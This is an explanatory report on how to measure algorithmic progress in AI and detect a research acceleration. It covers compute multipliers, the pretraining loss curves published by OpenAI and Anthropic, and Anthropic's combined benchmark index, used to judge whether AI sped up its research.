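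This would explain how efficiency could grow tenfold a year even though, as Epoch AI points out, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs. The two models came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* how much of the gain depended on growing compute. Using the original figures, it finds that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, but would have improved only 155-fold if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. At that fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all the remaining gain still comes from replacing the LSTM.

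The evidence for scale dependence is fairly good, since the experiments measured it directly over a thirtyfold range of compute. The totals are much less certain, because they extrapolate from three days of training on eight old graphics processors. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the curves constrained to match their measured results, and from 17 to 2.16 million without that constraint.

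The paper may also have underestimated how many innovations are scale-dependent. It assumed a constant twofold gain from the mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, perhaps partly because of how the studies set up the comparison. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, argues that mixture-of-experts models and standard models need very different amounts of text per active parameter, so a study that trains both with the same ratio of text to active parameters will underestimate the gain.

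Some improvements also stop helping at larger scales. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering in which removing low-quality text helped small training runs, but the benefit shrank with more compute until it was better not to filter at all. A developer that relied on its small runs would count the filtering as progress, even though it would not help the large model.

Better data may nonetheless be the main reason for the most recent gains. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to innovations that need more compute to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their totals exclude any gains from better data.

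### Why the reference recipe changes the answer

If a new recipe's advantage depends on scale, a developer can correctly measure different rates of progress by using different old recipes as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year with more compute. Its models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

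This could make algorithmic progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If a company increases its training compute fourfold a year, the Transformer and LSTM exponents from the revised paper imply that its efficiency relative to the LSTM rises about 1.7-fold a year. If it starts increasing compute 16-fold a year instead, its efficiency rises about 2.9-fold a year. Measured in doublings, progress is now twice as fast without any new algorithmic ideas.

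No serious developer compares its models with an LSTM today, but any old reference can cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If a company always compares its latest recipe with the one it used in 2023, every scale-dependent change since then will keep adding to its apparent progress as its training runs grow. To measure what its researchers have found lately, the company has to update the reference.

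### Remeasuring at the current scale

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI companies probably already measure efficiency gains with their own training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves with little or no additional compute. Past rates of algorithmic progress would be a misleading guide to this if they depended on ever larger training runs. Davidson expects some distortion, but only a small amount, because companies likely measure their progress every few months against recent training recipes.

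Davidson illustrates the distortion with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026, using a better recipe, with 3 × 10^25. The natural calculation estimates how much compute the 2025 recipe would have needed to match the 2026 model. If it would have needed 10^26 operations, the new recipe is about 3.3 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

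The company can instead hold compute at the 2025 level. It trains the 2026 recipe with 10^25 operations, or estimates its performance at that scale from smaller runs, and works out how much compute the 2025 recipe would need to match it. In Davidson's example the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the gain is 2.5-fold. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is the part of the gain that depended on the larger training run.

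The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer illustrates how much frequent measurement helps. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year and adopts an innovation whose benefit depends as strongly on scale. If it uses the natural calculation, growth in compute will have inflated the innovation's multiplier by about 11% after three months and about 53% after a year. After five years, the multiplier will be more than eight times what it was at adoption. If the company instead updates its reference every quarter, the innovation becomes part of the reference and adds nothing further.

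Measurement errors matter more when the company measures every quarter. A recipe that improves threefold a year improves only about 1.3-fold in a quarter, so a 10% error in the multiplier amounts to about a third of the quarter's progress. The company can instead measure less often. If it holds compute fixed, changes in compute won't distort the result, however long the interval is.

When judging whether research has sped up, the distortion matters mainly if it changes over time. If compute grows at the same rate throughout, the natural calculation inflates the earlier and later rates of progress similarly, and their ratio may be about right. If the company starts enlarging its training runs faster, the calculation will exaggerate the acceleration, and if it stops enlarging them, the calculation will understate a real acceleration. The fixed-compute calculation is therefore better for detecting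 a speedup, even though Davidson proposed it to answer a different question.

Davidson is still guessing how companies measure their progress and how large the gains are, and asks them to publish data to replace the invented numbers. The two calculations require the older recipe's scaling curve, the new model's performance and compute, and the new recipe's performance at the older model's compute. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and a colleague, James Tillman, also argue for publication, because companies hold the data that would settle such questions. A company could release the multipliers without describing the methods behind them, but outsiders would then have to trust that it had tuned the old recipe properly.

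### Reinforcement learning

A developer could measure gains in reinforcement learning in much the same way. It would start from one pretrained model, train copies of it with the old and new reinforcement learning recipes at several compute budgets, and test them on tasks that neither recipe used in training. The multiplier is again how many times as much compute the old recipe needs to reach the new one's score.

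The curves are harder to use, however, because scores can level off. Suppose the old recipe succeeds on 40% of the test tasks with one unit of compute, 47% with two, 50.5% with four, 52.3% with eight and 53.1% with sixteen, and would never get past 54%. If the new recipe reaches 50.5% with one unit, its multiplier is 4. If it reaches 53.1% with two units, the multiplier is 8. If it reaches 55% with four, there is no multiplier, because no amount of compute would let the old recipe catch up. Gundlach and colleagues mention the same difficulty for any method whose performance plateaus.

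Small experiments are also a poor guide to gains from reinforcement learning. A model that almost never succeeds at a task gives the training process nothing to reinforce, so reinforcement learning may barely work below a certain model size. Forethought cites evidence that small models also level off much lower than large ones. It thinks these gains probably depend strongly on scale, but says nobody has produced a relationship between compute and efficiency nearly as clean as the one for pretraining loss.

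The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning is probably valuable mainly because it improves performance on tasks unlike those in training, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. A developer that tests on familiar tasks might give a high multiplier to a recipe that only fits those tasks better. The result depends on earlier choices too, including the pretrained model and the data. A new reinforcement learning recipe could greatly improve this year's pretrained model but not last year's, so the developer would need to test both the old and new recipes on both models before crediting the gain to either stage.

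### The cost of running models

Some research makes models more efficient to run without saving any training compute. The developer can measure this gain by comparing how much compute, money or time the old and new systems need per answer at the same score. The result depends on the unit. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a way of organizing the calculations on a chip that saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged. A developer that counts only operations would record no progress from FlashAttention.

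Confusing gains in training efficiency with gains in running efficiency can lead to the wrong conclusion about how much compute an advance needed. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. One of its examples was multi-query attention, which reduces the information a model has to keep in memory while it writes. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that multi-query attention mainly made models cheaper to run. People may have seen little benefit at small scale because they did not care much about running costs then, and the benefit at large scale was easy to calculate in advance.

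Outsiders can try to estimate these gains from prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate from *Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, that efficiency improved about threefold a year. *Price of Progress* used open models, which many companies can offer, to reduce the influence of profit margins, then divided out the falling price of hardware. A developer knows its own costs and does not need to infer them from prices.

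For reasoning models, though, it is hard to separate the compute used for training from the compute used to answer questions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which give longer answers, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute but uses five times as much compute per answer, whether it is more efficient overall depends on how many questions people ask it. The developer can calculate the training multiplier at several fixed limits on compute per answer, and will probably get a different multiplier for each.

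## Pretraining loss as a record of progress

Developers mostly keep their compute multipliers private. In late 2026, though, OpenAI and Anthropic both published the pretraining loss of their models going back more than three years, which gives outsiders some of the data they need to estimate those multipliers.

### How loss works

A language model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text.

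Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

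### The two published curves

*OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many researchers were already alarmed by METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled when an unreleased Anthropic model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. At the time, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to loss. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they would show competitors where the company stood.

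OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of internal code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.279 by June 2024. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, reached 0.237. The best of three unreleased models, from November, had a loss of 0.225.

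Anthropic's losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company tests on its own code and in its own units. Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but the units alone could produce a gap this large, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's models predict better. For example, if a model splits 1,000 characters of code into 300 tokens and has a loss of 0.9 per token, its total loss is 270, or 0.27 per character. A model that predicts the same code equally well but splits it into 270 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the same 0.27 per character.

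*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Strictly speaking, slopes have units too, so a fall of 0.02 a year at Anthropic need not equal a fall of 0.02 a year at OpenAI. But each company can cancel the units by dividing its recent slope by its own earlier slope, which gives an acceleration factor.

### The case for using loss

Pachocki has good reasons to like pretraining loss as a measure. It reflects a broad range of abilities in a single number and, unlike many benchmarks, has not reached a ceiling. OpenAI could give GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra the same test and learn something about both, whereas a benchmark hard enough for the later model would mostly show that the earlier one fails. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which might give some warning of abilities that nobody has tested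 for. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Private code also helps, because it is less likely than public benchmark questions to leak into training data. OpenAI already relied on its internal code for this reason when it trained GPT-4.5, according to an article hosted by the software company Weights & Biases.

It is harder to know what a given loss means in practice. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This matters less for measuring the pace of research, which only requires that the loss fall when pretraining improves.

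### Reading an acceleration from the curves

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a roughly sevenfold acceleration. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as about 4-fold to 10-fold.

The early slope is the weak part of this calculation. Much of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After that, Mowshowitz points out, pretraining barely improved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Between GPT-4 and o3, loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.902 in two years, or roughly 0.004 a year. Using only those two models as the baseline would make the acceleration factor about 40, but an error of 0.005 in GPT-4's loss could change that to 25 or to more than 100. Dividing by a developer's earlier progress on a measure gives a huge and nearly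 meaningless number when that progress was close to zero.

Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, as 机器之心 points out, but by much less. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. These are crude estimates, each based on only two models. The comparison also exaggerates the change because it switches from released models to an internal one, and Anthropic has its models internally for some time before it releases them. For example, an internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later.

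Even if OpenAI's acceleration is real, AI assistance may not be the cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous gw, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. In this account, OpenAI could then do several larger training runs in quick succession with compute it had not been able to use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to improve on it.

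The backlog explanation fits the long flat stretch in the data well. But a backlog eventually runs out, so this explanation will be much less convincing if loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall had not obviously stopped, though one model is weak evidence.

### Separating algorithms from compute

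The published charts plot loss against time, so they cannot separate better recipes from larger training runs.

Under the scaling law from the previous section, with an exponent of 0.05, cutting reducible loss by 10% requires about eight times the effective compute, since 0.9^(−20) ≈ 8.2. Two developers could achieve this reduction with identical loss curves but different amounts of algorithmic progress. If one used eight times the training compute, it has hardly improved its training recipe. If the other only doubled its compute, its recipe improvements have given it a new compute multiplier of about 4.

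To check a claim of acceleration, an outsider would need the training compute of each run and a scaling law fitted to the same test text. They could then convert each loss into effective compute, divide it by the actual compute, and see whether the resulting ratio had begun to grow faster. Kaplan has given only an upper limit on the compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which is not enough for this calculation.

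Converting loss to effective compute also matters because part of the loss is irreducible, so equal falls in loss do not represent equal progress. Suppose that no model could get below 0.5 on OpenAI's test. With the same exponent, going from 0.90 to 0.88 would take about 2.8 times the effective compute, while going from 0.76 to 0.74 would take about 5 times, because the second step removes a larger share of the remaining reducible loss. A straight line on a loss chart can therefore correspond to accelerating growth in effective compute. On these assumptions, the sevenfold figure would, if anything, understate how much faster effective compute is growing.

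### Ways to move the number

Loss is sensitive to details that have little to do with how capable a model is. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so it has infinite perplexity on any text that contains the letter, but it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise.

Unfamiliar formatting can have a similar but milder effect. If a model gives each correct token in a file a probability of 0.4, its loss is 0.92. If one token in a hundred is instead a formatting mark that was rare in the model's training data, and the model gives it a probability of only 0.0001, the loss rises to 1.00. That increase of 0.08 is as large as the improvement OpenAI's models made in half a year of 2026, and a little training on files in the right format might remove it.

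机器之心 reports that Kaplan's post describes several other ways a developer can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. It can change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use a different kind of objective, such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage rather than predicting the next token. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer that wanted to stay under a limit would give up almost nothing by doing this.

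A developer that wants to show faster progress has the opposite incentive. It could train on more text that resembles the test, and something like this may have happened unintentionally at OpenAI. One critic objected that recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss on code would improve faster than their general ability to predict text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI says the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the company did not correct for longer tokens, the chart would understate the progress between those two models and exaggerate the later acceleration.

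Ivanov's measurements make the worry about code less serious. Ivanov tested open-weight models on separate mixes of web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training cutoffs. Models that did well on one mix generally did well on the others. However, the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's curve relies on a single dataset.

### Progress that loss leaves out

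Kaplan's most damaging objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The models below come from 2024 and 2025, when both companies were making large gains of this kind. AECI is Anthropic's combined benchmark score.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
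| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss figures alone miss some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's progress. Loss did not improve between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and barely improved between GPT-4o and o3, but scores rose by 10 and 22 points respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. More recently, Fable 5.1's loss was only 0.002 below Fable 5's, but its AECI was nearly five points higher.

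Pretraining loss can also overstate overall progress. METR found that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public version of this kind of score, did not accelerate nearly as much in 2026 as the decline in OpenAI's pretraining loss. If a company moves researchers and compute from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, its loss will fall faster even if its research as a whole is no more productive. A loss series is therefore good evidence about pretraining but rather weak evidence about overall progress, unless one also knows how the company divided its effort.

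Ivanov tried to measure how much progress loss misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokenizers, and fitted an equation of this form:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is how much the score rises per year among models with the same pretraining loss. The estimate is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so models at fixed loss improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading developers, a limit on loss could at most halve their pace of progress, and a loss curve would leave out about half of that progress.

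The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was about the same whichever mix of text Ivanov used. But the sample has only 19 models, and looking at only one developer's models could change the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the error bars. The coefficient c also captures anything else that improved with time at a given loss. For example, developers of open-weight models may have tuned them more closely to benchmarks, or trained them on the outputs of stronger closed models, which a company at the frontier cannot do to the same extent.

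Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, particularly if a limit on loss led developers to put all their effort into the later stages of training. The estimate may also be too low for periods when developers introduce a new kind of training in those stages. All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning, which separates GPT-4o from o1 in Kaplan's comparison.

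## Combined benchmark scores as a record of progress

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Benchmarks test the finished model, but each one soon becomes too easy, so analysts combine many tests of different difficulty into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI, to check whether its progress has sped up.

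### How the scale works

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve when plotted against capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

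Because model capability and benchmark difficulty share a scale, one can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, and both it and a harder one have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, at 140. It scores 27% on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above A's capability, at 150. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is also 150. B is therefore 10 points more capable than A and should score about 88% on the easy benchmark.

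B's lead depends heavily on the hard benchmark's slope. If that slope were 0.2, the same scores would put the benchmark's difficulty at 145, and B would be only 5 points ahead. Three scores are not enough to work out the slopes, so Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from a large collection of results. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not assume the steady rise in capability over time.

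### What a point means

Test scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Expected scores stay the same if ten is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts.

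Equal gains on the index multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten more points multiply the odds by about 2.7. But Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the index, and research effort is one example. Going from 150 to 160 could take many more experiments than going from 130 to 140 did, or fewer if a new technique helps with many tests at once. The index could therefore rise at a steady rate even if researchers were getting much more done each year, because good ideas could be getting harder to find.

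Dividing one slope by another removes the arbitrary unit, as it does for loss. The result still depends on the assumption that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

### Anthropic's version and the slope ratio

Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026 in the system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used Epoch AI's method and added its own benchmarks, so the fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two halves of the data are weakly linked, and AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

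To look for an acceleration, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and drops any model that did not beat its predecessors. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints for Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page about the method, lists the slopes in points per year:

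| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes agree well, but the later ones depend on very few models. With the last breakpoint, the later slope essentially compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. A slope of 67.4 points per year amounts to a rise of about 11 points over those two months. If Anthropic had published the same model with the same score a month later, the slope would have been about 45 and the ratio about 2.9. The ratio depends too much on one release date to be good evidence about the pace of research.

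Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by testing whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It describes the ratio as relatively stable when groups are removed, but concludes in the same card that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. The second description seems to match the table better.

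The ratio also depends on the choice of earlier period. Epoch AI thinks that progress across the field had already sped up in early 2024, so a baseline that reached further back would have a lower slope and make the ratio higher.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and reported both models' combined benchmark scores. It fitted a line to the scores of the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, a level the line would have reached roughly five months later. Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 point above the line, which was within the error bars.

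Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign if AI is the likely cause, and two of the three ratios were at least 2. Anthropic concluded that AI was not the cause. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who made the advances, who said they had done so without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research". It published few details because the advances were commercially sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more.

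Outsiders cannot check this, and it covers only the gains that Anthropic could identify. AI may also have helped in less visible ways, such as by letting researchers rule out bad ideas sooner, and people may forget such help when they explain where an advance came from. But Anthropic also had reason to distrust accounts that gave AI more credit. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

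Mythos Preview's score also cannot show how much the model itself would speed up later research, because any AI contribution to its development came from earlier, weaker models. When METR (2026) tested a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, before release, it asked separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model, and whether using the finished model would do so now. A capability trend can help answer the first question, but it cannot help with the second until the next models have been scored.

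Because of the same delay, Opus 4.7's ordinary score is weak evidence that Mythos Preview did not speed up research. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its researchers had much chance to use Mythos Preview.

### A jump or a new pace?

The next few frontier models offered a better test, because a faster pace would carry them further and further above the old line and a one-time jump would not. Anthropic refits the whole scale whenever it adds data, so models can have more than one score:

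| Model | Date of first score listed | First score | 95% range | Score in September refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | June | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 162.0 |

In June, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. The company took this as evidence against compounding gains and described the old line as "simply shifted up". The score had risen 2.4 points in about two months, compared with 2.3 at the old pace. But even at twice the old pace, it would have risen only about 4.5 points, and the uncertainty range for Mythos 5 alone extends about 4 points either way. Errors that the two models share partly cancel in a comparison, but it was still too soon to tell whether gains were compounding.

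Better evidence came in September, when a new fit placed Mythos 5.1 2.5 points above Mythos 5. Adding the June difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview gives a gain of 4.9 points in the five months after Mythos Preview. The old pace would have produced 5.7 points, and twice that pace would have produced 11.3. Anthropic concluded that the jump was "a one-time event".

However, the scores changed while Anthropic was making these comparisons. Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between the June and September fits, more than half of what the old trend would add in a quarter. An analyst who took each model's score from its own system card would find Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5, although Mythos 5.1 scored 1.3 points higher than Opus 5 in the September fit.

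A later revision has an even larger effect. Kaplan's December figures put Fable 5.1 nearly five points above Fable 5. The Fable models are the public versions of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, which were only 2.5 points apart in September. Newer tests may explain the wider gap, or the extra safeguards on the public versions may have affected their scores. Using the December gap would raise the five-month gain from 4.9 points to more than 7. The yearly pace would rise from about 12 points, slightly below the old trend, to about 18, clearly above it.

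In each system card from this period, Anthropic said that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, and it repeated this on September 22 in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. But its August risk report had mentioned early signs of possible acceleration, and Anthropic acknowledged that its indicators would be slow to pick up a recent change. It also considered its use of AI a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If that is right, a straight line does not show that AI contributed little, because progress might otherwise have slowed. Outsiders can check little of this. When METR published its own assessment in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

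### Was Mythos Preview just a bigger model?

A bigger training run can raise the AECI without any improvement in methods. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives this as one of the most likely explanations for the jump. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests it was about five times as large.

Estimates from Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, allow a rough check. On their original scale, the two models that now anchor the ECI were 0.84 units apart, so an ECI point is about 0.042 units. Using their average estimate of how capability rises with compute, one point corresponds to about 28% more training compute. If the same is roughly true of an AECI point, a jump of 5.8 points is equivalent to using about 4.3 times as much compute as the trend would predict. Their lowest and highest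 estimates of the effect of compute give about 7.6 times and 3.4 times. If Anthropic trained a model five times as large on a similar amount of text, the extra compute could therefore account for the whole jump.

That assumption is very uncertain, because a larger model does not have to be trained on as much text, and price is only a rough guide to size. Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations makes an enormous training run somewhat less likely, but it may not apply to Mythos Preview.

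Mowshowitz favoured the size explanation, arguing in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7's place on the old line showed roughly how much Mythos Preview had gained from being larger.

When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic reported that it was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, at about the level of Mythos 5. If Opus 5 was no larger than earlier Opus models, size cannot explain its score. Anthropic may have applied the research behind Mythos Preview to a smaller model, or distilled Opus 5 partly from a Mythos model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how much compute each model used, which the AECI does not include.

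### Comparing Claude with other companies' models

Soon after the release of Mythos Preview, the writer Ramez Naam estimated that its AECI score was equivalent to about 161 on the public ECI scale, close to the trend for the whole field. Todd at first treated this as a conflict between two indexes and guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks. A commenter pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data.

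Both charts can be right because they make different comparisons. Anthropic compared its new model with its own past models, while Naam compared it with the best from any company. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, as Todd noted, so it could rise well above its own trend just by catching up. A sudden gain from catching up is weaker evidence of faster research, since it may come from using other companies' ideas.

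Todd had also heard that the estimate was slightly too high because Anthropic had mistakenly used the improved October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its anchor at 130, instead of the June original. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the 20 points between the anchors would cover a smaller difference in capability, which would stretch the scale by about 24% according to the scores that Ho and colleagues published for these models. A model that belongs at 160 would then appear at about 162. The slope ratio would not change, because the mistake would stretch both slopes equally. Anthropic's later cards use the June version.

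### Problems with the tests

Developers can train models to do well on tests. This would affect an acceleration factor if a company began to do more of it, but not if it inflated every model's score equally. When Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the model did much better than Opus 5 on a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized training for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on the tests that required the most judgement and open-ended reasoning.

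A combined score can also favour the company that chooses the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. If Anthropic tracks mostly the skills it is trying to improve, the AECI will rise faster than a more balanced index. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It calculates error bars by refitting the scale 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on particular tests, but it cannot reveal a bias that most of the tests share.

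Saturation makes the newest scores the least certain. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.4 points of capability, while going from 97% to 98% corresponds to a gain of about 4. A few questions can therefore change the estimate a lot for a model that scores near 100%. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its combined score depended heavily on the few that were not.

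Saturation could hide an acceleration or exaggerate one. If some questions have wrong answer keys, even a perfect model cannot reach 100%, and the fit will underestimate the strongest models. New, hard benchmarks can cause the opposite error. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests because few models have done well on them. The first model to do well may then be rated too highly until results from other models correct the difficulty estimate.

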